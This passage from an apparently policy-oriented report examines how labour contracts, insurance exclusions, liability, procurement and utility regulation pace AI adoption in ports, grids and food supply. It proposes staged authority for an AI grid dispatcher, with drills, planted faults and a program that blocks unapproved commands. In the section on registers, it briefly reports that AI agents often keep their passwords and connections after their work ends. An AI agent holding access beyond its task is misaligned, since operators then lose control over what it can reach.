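The cost of the contract depends on what the ports would have gained from automation. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Terminal Automation in Southern California* (2022), which West Coast employers commissioned, found that the two automated container terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach handled 44% more containers per acre than the other eleven. Paid union hours rose 31.5% at those two between 2015 and 2021, compared with 13.9% elsewhere. But two terminals are a small sample, and a terminal that attracts more ships will need more workers whether or not automation replaces some of them.

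Studies of more ports are less favourable to automation. Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021) summarises a report by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body. The Forum counted 53 terminals with some automation and found that they were generally no more productive than conventional ones. A study for the International Transport Workers' Federation, a global union body whose interests are opposed to the employers', also found no evidence that full automation raises productivity.

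Tsagkaris and Moschovou (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on the Efficiency of Port Container Terminals*, compared 20 Mediterranean ports and found that the more automated ones were slightly less efficient. This is weak evidence about automated cranes, because their automation index also counted digital systems, investment and research projects, and relied on published information. Piraeus in Greece was rated low on automation partly because it had published little, yet it was among the most efficient ports on one of the two efficiency measures. Tsagkaris and Moschovou don't claim automation caused the difference, and suggest poor training and incomplete integration may explain it.

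The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed 34 port authorities, terminal operators and other industry bodies for its report *Port Technology*. Two operators said their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. Fog and rain can obscure the view of a crane's cameras, and people still have to handle unexpected events. Other interviewees reported safer work and more capacity. Several said it could take 10 to 20 years or more to recover the cost of automated cargo equipment, by which time it would be due for replacement.

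Managers of automated terminals also misjudged some of the benefits. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Container Terminal Automation* reports that the cost of handling each container fell less than they had expected. Safety, their main reason for automating, improved about as much as they had hoped. Automation freed them from labour disputes more than they had expected, which helps to explain why it is so bitterly contested.

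The ban on full automation therefore probably does little harm to most East Coast ports at present. The contract still lets them pack containers more densely by installing remotely operated yard cranes, provided there is at least one operator per machine when the terminal is serving ships and trucks at once. USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) says one terminal nearly doubled its volume with modern yard cranes. The rule on operators also preserves some manual fallback, since people keep practising the work.

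The ban on AI in clerical work may mean giving up larger gains. Most of the people GAO interviewed said that automating processes, such as checking trucks at the gate, had improved performance, but they disagreed about automated cranes. So the contract restricts AI most in an area where the evidence for automation is fairly good. If AI gets much better at planning before 2030, the lost gains will grow.

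### Insurers begin to exclude AI

A company's general liability policy pays when its business injures someone or damages their property. Until recently, most policies didn't mention AI. The law firm Fenwick explains that insurers often covered it implicitly, which left both sides unsure what a policy would pay for. Insurers have begun to remove the ambiguity, mostly by excluding AI. In 2025, for example, the American insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. It rules out claims involving almost any use of AI.

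The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard clauses for the industry, released its own generative AI exclusions in January 2026. ISO's *Exclusion* (2025) applies to the part of a policy that insures a company's products and finished work, and removes cover there for injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a notice from an association of insurance agents, describes a broader version for general liability. Insurers can choose whether to use these clauses. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, an Australian trade report, says commercial insurers have started using them but does not say how many.

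ISO defines generative AI as a system trained on data with "the ability to create content or responses". An AI agent built on a language model clearly fits this definition. A model that predicts tomorrow's electricity demand is harder to classify, because a lawyer could argue that a forecast is a response. If a grid company used both and then had a fire, the company might have to go to court to find out whether its insurance covered the damage.

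Insurers have good reason to be wary of AI. They can pay for one warehouse fire because most warehouses don't burn down in the same year, but a faulty model could affect thousands of customers at once. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the loss.

An insurer that excludes AI from its cover can encourage adoption that a high premium might have prevented. Suppose a haulage company with assets of $10 million could save $600,000 a year by letting AI control the trucks in its yard, with a 1% chance each year of an accident that costs other people $50 million. An insurer might charge $700,000 a year for full cover, and if the company had to buy it, the system would not be worth installing. If the insurer excludes AI instead, the company risks losing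 at most its own $10 million, an average of $100,000 a year. It would then gain $500,000 a year from the system, although the expected harm to others is also $500,000 a year.

A premium acts like a tax on adoption only if the company can't avoid it, and no general law requires operators to insure their AI. The haulier could also turn down the $700,000 policy and go uninsured. Lenders and customers often ask for proof of insurance, but the usual certificate doesn't list every exclusion. Nuclear power is different because American law requires the owner of a large reactor to carry $500 million of liability insurance and contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more.

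An insurance exclusion is more likely to slow down a large utility, which has much more to lose. Specialist insurers also cover AI that fails to perform as expected, and they test the model before setting a price. Such policies could reward careful operators, but insurers will find it hard to price failures so rare that nobody has seen one.

### Who pays after an accident?

The EU has made it easier to claim compensation from software makers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software, including AI, but exempts free and open-source software supplied non-commercially. The 1985 law it replaces left it unclear whether software was a product. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

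An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm, not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant shows that this is likely. The maker can also be liable for a bad update, for failing to supply a security update, or for what a system learns after the sale, as long as the maker still controls the product.

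If an AI dispatcher wrongly cut the power to a street and a patient's breathing machine stopped, the patient's family could sue the dispatcher's vendor under the directive. A supermarket whose food spoiled in the same blackout could not, because only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property not used solely for business, and lost personal data. The directive therefore doesn't cover the losses of businesses, which bear much of the cost of an infrastructure failure.

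Claims against the grid company itself would normally depend on national law, which often requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier when AI was involved, but dropped it in 2025.

Fault is also the usual test in the United States. In a negligence case, the claimant must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. That is difficult when the company followed normal practice and nobody can explain the model's decision. Most states also have strict liability for defective products, but courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

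Utilities have further protection. After the 1977 blackout in New York, a jury found the electricity company Con Edison grossly negligent. But in 1985 the state's highest court rejected a claim by a tenant who had fallen on a dark staircase, because his landlord, not the tenant, bought the electricity for that part of the building. The court feared that liability to everyone in the city would be unlimited.

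Between companies, the contract often decides who pays. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over the 2024 outage, which Delta said cost it about $500 million. CrowdStrike argued that their contract capped any payment at a small fraction of that. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed most of the case to continue, including a claim of gross negligence, which such caps often don't cover. Cases like this take years, and other customers may install similar software in the meantime.

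Even a perfect court can't collect more than a company has. Suppose a grid company worth $2 billion runs a 1% risk each year of a blackout that would cost $10 billion, and could eliminate the risk for $50 million a year. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so society would want the company to spend the money. But the company can lose at most $2 billion, which makes its own expected loss $20 million a year, so its owners would do better to take the risk.

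Something like this happened in California, where the electricity company PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing wildfire claims that it estimated at more than $30 billion. Its equipment had started many of the fires. It paid victims partly in its own shares, and they received only part of what they were owed. The company kept operating because millions of people needed its electricity. The state then set up a fund to pay for future fires, with about half the money coming from customers.

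### What a buyer can ask for

Before it signs a contract, an operator can refuse any system that doesn't meet its conditions. Suppose a port authority is buying AI software to schedule its cranes. It could require:

- logs of every recommendation and action, in a format that it can read without the supplier's software;
- a year's notice before the supplier withdraws the product, with the right to take its data elsewhere;
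- a second supplier that already handles part of the work;
- an acceptance test in which staff run the port for a day without the AI.

The test costs much less than discovering later that nobody can work without the software. A second supplier costs more and may add little protection if both suppliers rent the same underlying model, so the port should ask which models they use. Requiring a second supplier has a long history in computing. When IBM chose Intel's processor for its first personal computer, it insisted on one, and Intel licensed the design to its rival AMD.

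Public buyers can apply such terms on a large scale. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to guard against dependence on a single AI vendor, for instance by securing the right to move their data and models. A companion memo classifies AI as "high-impact" by default when it controls safety-critical parts of infrastructure such as dams and power grids. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them and stop using any that don't comply, although their own officials can grant waivers. These rules cover AI that the government itself uses, including at its many dams, but not AI used by private utilities.

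In the EU, purchasing rules cover more infrastructure companies. Many electricity, water and port companies must hold open tenders for larger contracts, even if they are privately owned, because they operate under special rights. In March 2025 a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated voluntary model clauses for AI contracts. However, a cheap monthly subscription will often fall below the tender threshold of about €430,000.

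Buyers have the least bargaining power after they have signed a contract. A vendor may add AI to existing software in an update, and a small water company can't rewrite a large supplier's standard terms. It could negotiate jointly with other companies, but they would then all depend on the same supplier. Many buyers also don't want strict terms, since the manager who buys the system often hopes to save money with it.

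### Who pays the utility's bill?

When a state utility commission decides whether an electricity company may recover the cost of an investment from its customers, it can insist on the same logs, exit rights and fallback options a careful buyer would demand.

Commissions already approve spending on AI, usually as part of something larger. In 2025 Colorado's commission approved Xcel Energy's plan to spend about $1.9 billion over three years to reduce wildfire risk. Most of the money is for work such as strengthening and inspecting power lines, but the plan also includes cameras that use AI to detect smoke. The cameras raise an alarm and people decide what to do, so they were easy to approve. Spending on an AI dispatcher that acts alone would be much harder to approve.

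Virginia's treatment of smart meters shows how a commission can slow down a technology without banning it. In January 2019 the state's commission refused to let Dominion Energy charge customers for most of a plan to modernise its grid, including the meters. It refused the meters again in March 2020, because the company had no adequate plan for the flexible electricity prices that would have made them worthwhile. It approved them in January 2022, after Dominion made a better case. Customers waited three years for any benefits, but they avoided paying for the meters before the company knew how to use them.

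A utility can avoid such a decision by paying for a small AI subscription from its existing budget, and the savings may go to its shareholders until the next price review. Cost recovery can also speed up adoption, because utilities usually earn a profit on what they invest, and a commission that readily accepts AI projects gives them a reason to propose more.

### Which lever acts soonest, and for whom?

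The port contract, purchasing terms and some commission reviews apply before a system goes live. Insurance terms usually change once a year, at renewal, and liability works mainly through fear of a lawsuit that may be years away.

| Lever | When it acts | What it reaches | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port contract | Before purchase; about six months plus arbitration if the sides disagree | Unionised container terminals from Maine to Texas, until 2030 | Union members and employers |
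| Insurance | At renewal | Companies that buy cover and have assets to protect | Insurers' owners, within limits set by state regulators |
| Liability | After harm, often by years | Harms that the law recognises, up to what the company can pay | Courts |
| Purchasing terms | Before signing or renewal | One buyer's suppliers | The buyer, and voters if it is public |
| Utility cost recovery | Before or after the spending, depending on the case | Regulated utilities' larger investments | Commissioners, whom governors appoint or voters elect |

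Unions, insurers, courts and buyers each mostly protect the people they answer to. An insurer that excludes AI from its coverage protects itself even if the operator keeps using the system. In 2030 the dockworkers could trade their limits on AI for higher pay, and the shops and factories that depend on the ports would have no vote on the deal.

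## What would a realistic pacing strategy contain?

A realistic strategy would let companies adopt most AI freely and slow down only the uses whose failure would do serious harm. Operators would record where AI acts, give it more authority only after it passes tests, limit their dependence on any one supplier, and agree on emergency rules in advance. Published proposals support parts of this strategy, though most would change the form of adoption more than its pace. Operators and regulators could start much of the strategy under existing law.

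### What the published proposals ask for

*Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023) comes closest to providing a method for deciding where to delay AI. It was written by Chris Sledjeski, an analyst at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Sledjeski proposes that officials should define unacceptable consequences before anyone decides whether to use AI for a function. They would start with all critical infrastructure and narrow it to the sectors that depend on AI, then to the functions AI supports, and then to the functions whose disruption could do national damage. They would choose which hardware and software to protect last.

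After a 2013 executive order, the US government listed the organisations where a cyberattack could be catastrophic, but it left protection mostly voluntary. Sledjeski writes that ten years later, critical infrastructure sectors still had no common minimum level of cybersecurity, and that those with a history of security regulation, such as electricity, had made the most progress. An AI pacing strategy that relies only on voluntary measures will probably have the same result.

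Crichton and colleagues reported on a June 2024 workshop, which took place before AI agents were common. Participants from five sectors favoured caution in using generative AI for sensitive tasks. They wanted shared facilities for testing AI, more mutual assistance between companies, and a named person responsible for AI risk in each company. One participant called that risk a "hot potato" that executives pass around. Following this advice would delay some deployments, but each company would decide for how long.

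In their study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton and colleagues want governments and companies to apply to AI the established ways of making technology resilient. This would slow AI deployment only where a company had to finish a safeguard first.

The Internet Security Alliance, an American industry group, asked the same four questions about AI of security chiefs from defence, energy, finance, healthcare and information technology. It then used AI tools to compare their five reports. Larry Clinton, the alliance's president, writes that security chiefs in all five sectors found that AI adoption was moving faster than governance, and preferred incentives to uniform mandates. This is weak evidence of a consensus, because security chiefs who answer the same questions are likely to raise similar concerns. The study also didn't include food or freight.

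In its information technology paper, the Internet Security Alliance (2026) proposes certification and validation before AI enters critical infrastructure, along with mandatory inventories of AI systems. Of the alliance's demands, certification and validation are the most likely to change the pace of deployment. If an assessor could refuse the certificate, the requirement would be a form of prior approval.

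| Proposal | Pace or form? | Authors' interest |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE, 2023 | Both, since officials may decide against using AI | Could win government work ranking the risks |
| Crichton and colleagues, 2024 | Mostly form | Microsoft paid for the workshop, and co-authors came from Microsoft, a bank and a utility trade group |
| Pendleton and colleagues, 2026 | Mostly form | One author, Bob Kolasky, is an executive at Exiger, which sells supply-chain risk software |
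| Internet Security Alliance, 2026 | Form, apart from certification | Members would gain from tax incentives and protection from lawsuits |

The Internet Security Alliance's *Trusted AI for the Energy and Industrial Sector* (2026) is based on a presentation by an executive at GE Vernova, which makes turbines and grid equipment. The alliance also has an interest in its own growth, since the paper proposes that it become, within three years, the recognised body that brings sectors together on AI governance.

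MITRE, the workshop participants and the alliance have different interests, but all want to know more about where companies use AI. MITRE and the alliance would treat dangerous uses differently from harmless ones, and both worry about many companies using the same models. Pendleton and colleagues had already studied a similar danger in 2024: society's dependence on a handful of cloud companies.

### Sorting by consequence and reversibility

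A strategy can build on this with two questions about each use of AI. Would a failure quickly endanger lives, the economy or public order? Could the operator afford to return to its earlier way of working, and do so before serious harm began?

Suppose a food distributor's shops hold two days of stock. If its planners could take back ordering from an AI system within a day, the system is easy to reverse. If most of the planners have left and it would take three weeks to train new ones, the same software is hard to reverse. The two questions together give four treatments:

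| Treatment | Energy | Food | Finance | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt freely (low consequence, easy to reverse) | Chatbot for billing questions | Model that suggests one shop's promotions | Tool that summarises research | Chatbot that tells customers where a parcel is |
| Secure an exit before buying (low consequence, hard to reverse) | Maintenance model tied to one wind farm's turbines | Milking robots on one farm | Customer service at a small bank that has closed its call centre | A warehouse built around one supplier's robots |
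| Expand authority in stages (high consequence, easy to reverse) | AI dispatcher in a control room that still practises without it | Ordering at a national distributor whose planners stay in practice | Fraud model that blocks payments, with older rules as a backup | Crane scheduling at a major port whose planners can take over |
| Require outside approval (high consequence, hard to reverse) | Closed-loop control of a grid without enough trained staff to take over | Ordering for most of a country's shops after the planners have left | AI agents that send large payments between banks | A major port built with no way to run manually |

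The sorting gives operators a reason to keep a manual fallback. A port that designs its new terminal so people can run it without AI would have to expand the deployment in stages but wouldn't need outside approval. The port would lose that advantage if it stopped holding drills, so operators should repeat the sorting every year.

A pacing strategy also has to count small uses together when they share a model. If one supplier's software orders food for 5,000 independent shops, the shops could still adopt it freely, but the supplier would have to meet the conditions for high-consequence uses.

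Most of what companies now call AI would probably fall under the first treatment. This matters to critics such as Fist, Khan and colleagues, who want governments to minimise any slowdown in the spread of existing AI (*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*). They are writing about the pace of AI development, but an infrastructure strategy that delayed billing chatbots would also cause such a slowdown, for no good reason.

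### The register and the supplier cap

A company needs a register of its AI systems because it can't sort systems it doesn't know about. For each live system, the register would list the task, the step of authority, the supplier and model version, what the system can access, the manager responsible, and the date of the last successful drill without it. Some companies may start one for their own protection. National Law Review's *Technological Shifts Compel New Executive Orders for AI and Quantum Computing* already calls an AI risk register a "must-have" for companies that use AI.

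A company that builds its AI register by asking managers to fill in a form will miss AI that came inside purchased software. Clinton also reports that agents often keep their passwords and connections after their work is done. A better register would start from the company's own list of accounts and connections, and each agent's access would end on a set date unless someone renewed it.

A complete register would also help an attacker. Participants in the 2024 workshop pointed out that even a map of an operator's networks could become a target. The operator could therefore keep the details and give its regulator a short version covering only high-consequence uses. That would be enough for the regulator to set an adaptive speed limit, or to notice that a bank, a port and a power company all rely on the same model.

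Whenever a high-consequence system gains authority, the register should show the test results that justified it. If there are no results, the system stays on its present step. If a vendor's update gives the system a new power, the operator would likewise keep that power disabled until it had been tested.

Capping dependence on a supplier is harder. In *The AI Race Will Be Won By Countries That Can Recover*, Mukkamala cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for about 88% of companies' use of language models through direct software connections. Mukkamala runs a security company, and the estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Even if the true figure is lower, a rule barring any supplier from serving more than a fifth of companies would be unworkable for now.

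A more practical cap would limit how much of a service a single fault can interrupt. An operator should depend on any one supplier for no more of a service than it could replace if that supplier failed. Grid companies already hold enough reserve to cover the loss of their largest power station, and they could treat all the stations controlled by one AI model as a single station. For a food distributor, the limit would depend on how many orders its planners could place by hand before shops ran out of stock.

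### A hypothetical grid operator

The following company and its figures are fictional. A regional grid operator serves 3 million people and holds 600 megawatts of reserve. It wants an AI dispatcher that could save $10 million of fuel a year in closed-loop control. The state utility commission agrees to let it recover the cost from customers if it follows a five-year plan:

| Year | What the AI may do | Condition for moving on |
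|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write plans that nobody uses | A full year of plans, with no unsafe plan in the last six months |
| 2 | Advise | Plans as safe and cheap as the dispatchers' own on 50 test days; staff catch at least 18 of 20 planted faults; an eight-hour drill without the AI |
| 3 | Act with approval | 3,000 hours without a dangerous command, including the winter peak, and another drill |
| 4 | Control up to 300 megawatts by itself | Another 3,000 hours and another drill, with the model version then in use |
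| 5 | Control up to 600 megawatts by itself | No further growth without more reserve or a second, independent model |

In January of the second year, forecasters predict a 72-hour ice storm. A third of the dispatchers can't reach the control room. The vendor offers to let the AI run the whole grid alone until the storm ends, and the chief executive is tempted because dispatchers have accepted nearly all of the AI's recent advice. The handover would take less than an hour, because the company has already built and tested the control connection planned for year three, which sits behind a physical switch.

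The company wrote a rule for this situation the previous summer. It may give the AI temporary authority only if:

*B* > (3 / *h*) × *T* × *H*

*B* is the expected harm that the extra authority would prevent. *h* is the number of hours the AI has worked without a failure in similar conditions, *T* is how many hours the authority would last, and *H* is the harm from one failure. The highest failure rate consistent with *h* failure-free hours at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*h*, so the right-hand side is a cautious estimate of the harm the AI might do.

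The AI has been through only 60 hours of comparable storms, so it might fail as often as once every 20 hours, or 3.6 times during this one. If it controlled the whole grid, each failure could black out a city and cost $20 million. The company refuses to give it that control because the cautious estimate of harm from failures is $72 million, while the control would prevent about $4 million of harm.

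Its engineers suggest a narrower arrangement in which the AI could adjust six gas-fired power stations by up to 10 megawatts each, and a separate program would block every other command. The reserve could easily cover a mistake of that size, which would waste at most $50,000 of fuel. The estimate falls to $180,000. The change would also free one dispatcher on each shift to coordinate repairs, which the company values at $1 million. The company accepts, and after 72 hours the shift manager turns the switch off. The second-year trial then continues with every condition still in force.

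The rule depends on estimates that a hurried manager could adjust to get the answer they want. The company therefore sets *H* in advance for each set of limits, and asks someone outside the control room to estimate *B*. The value of *h* is harder to manipulate because it comes from the register. If the AI had 2,000 hours of storm experience, the estimate for the whole grid would be about $2.2 million, and the rule would allow full control. At 60 hours a year, gaining that experience would take more than 30 years. Simulated storms could provide the hours sooner, but only for faults that the simulator can reproduce.

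The plan also costs the company about $24 million over three years, or $8 for each person it serves. The company loses the full $10 million of savings in the first year and about $3 million in each of the next two, because advice captures only part of the benefit. It also spends $2.7 million a year on eight extra dispatchers, drills and an outside reviewer. On these figures, the slower rollout is worthwhile only if an immediate one would have caused more than one $20 million blackout on average. If the first two years suggest that this is unlikely, the company should ask the commission for a faster schedule.

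### Who could start, and who pays

Few parts of this strategy need a new law, at least in sectors that already have a strong regulator.

| Part | Who could start it now | Main cost | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Sector regulators and trade associations | Staff time | Taxpayers and association members |
| Register | Operators | Staff and software to track accounts | Operators, then their customers |
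| Evidence before authority | Operators, or utility commissions when they review spending | Drills, extra staff and delayed savings | Customers of regulated utilities, otherwise owners |
| Supplier cap | Buyers, at the next contract | A second supplier or more reserve | Operators, then their customers |
| Crisis rules | Operators, and regulators that can already waive rules | Drafting and exercises | Operators and regulators |

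American operators can't count on CISA to coordinate this. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported in October that the agency had no visible role in the government's latest AI security project. NIST could provide a common format for registers and drills through the voluntary guidance on AI in critical infrastructure that it outlined in April. *Draft concept note artificial intelligence risk management framework trustworthy AI* (NIST, 2026) includes plans for AI that loses performance gradually and alerts a supervisor when conditions turn bad.

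Companies could also organise themselves. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which is separate from the Internet Security Alliance, has nearly 50 large companies as members. Geller (2026) writes in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* that its biggest goal is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis, so it would be a natural place to draft emergency rules. Chief executives from food and agriculture joined in November, according to Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*. Members could safely share a register format or test methods, but competitors that agreed to delay a product might break competition law.

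Food and freight are the exception. A large distributor could start its own register and drills now, but most countries would need new legislation to require it to report them or seek outside approval.

Small operators would need financial help. Clinton proposes grants, tax incentives and cost sharing for them, and a government backstop for insurers, but doesn't estimate the expense. If a small water company's failure would harm a whole region, it's fair for taxpayers to cover part of the cost of preventing it.

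### Would established companies gain?

Requirements for testing and evidence would probably favor large companies and established vendors. A large utility can spread the cost of a test over millions of customers, and a vendor whose product has already run for three years has evidence that a new competitor lacks. Clinton warns that rules written for rich companies can drive small but essential providers out of a market, which makes everyone more dependent on those that remain.

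A regulator can reduce established vendors' advantage by letting operators share test results, so that a new vendor doesn't have to repeat its tests for each customer. It can also apply the strictest conditions to specific functions instead of whole companies. A new firm could then sell advisory tools while it gathers the evidence for closed-loop control. Some advantage would remain, because a new product would still lack three winters of operating experience.

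### Would it become paperwork?

Crichton and colleagues describe a "compliance culture" among infrastructure companies, which are used to pass-or-fail rules. An AI system that gives a safe answer 99.9% of the time doesn't fit such a rule. The SC Media opinion column *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* argues that rigid checklists "become obsolete before the ink dries".

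Drills and planted faults are harder to reduce to paperwork because they test whether people can actually run the grid for eight hours. A company could still choose an easy day for its drill, such as a mild Sunday in May, so the regulator should set some of the dates. Someone also has to judge the results, and the security chiefs in the alliance's study reported that there aren't yet enough competent assessors. That shortage is a good reason to require outside approval only for uses that are both dangerous and hard to reverse.

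### Can small operators comply?

A water company with twelve employees can't run a five-year trial, and if its plants are simple, it may not need one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), a 100-day volunteer project, is preparing advice for operators with little money for cybersecurity. It suggests that such operators may be safer with fewer connections, and proposes a "Day Without Internet" drill in which staff run the service by hand. The drill would also show whether staff could manage without an AI system that a supplier hosts online.

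Small operators that want to give AI more authority could share the cost of testing it. The US Department of Energy already has a voluntary programme, CyTRICS, in which government experts test energy equipment for security weaknesses, and the Internet Security Alliance wants to extend this approach to AI. Electricity companies also lend one another cybersecurity staff in emergencies. One test of a widely used model would help hundreds of small companies, though each would still have to check its own connections and fallback.

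### Attackers don't wait

Defensive uses of AI need a faster track within a pacing strategy, because hackers won't follow its schedule. RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) proposes that experts meet in cycles of four to six weeks to turn the latest results on AI code analysis into advice for operators.

Defensive AI is harder to pace when it has to act. According to the GE Vernova presentation, a company often has to shut down a whole operational technology site because it can't isolate one infected component. An AI system with the power to do this could stop an attack in seconds, or cause the outage the attacker wanted. Operators can decide in advance which actions the system may take alone. They could let it disconnect office laptops from the start, because that is easy to undo. They should require the same evidence before letting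 it disconnect a substation as they would before giving it any other control over the grid.

### Other countries move first

A country that tests AI longer than its rivals may lose business to them, mainly in ports and financial markets. But in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that countries also compete over the long run to gain the most from AI, net of the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. He also argues, using four scenarios, that even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive one.

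These are scenarios, so they can't show how many customers a cautious port would lose while it waited. Jackson's argument works best where accidents are frequent or very expensive. If a rival port runs for ten years without a serious failure, it will have gained from starting early. To limit that risk, a cautious port could match its rival on advisory uses, such as better loading plans, and delay closed-loop control only where its staff couldn't yet take over from the system.
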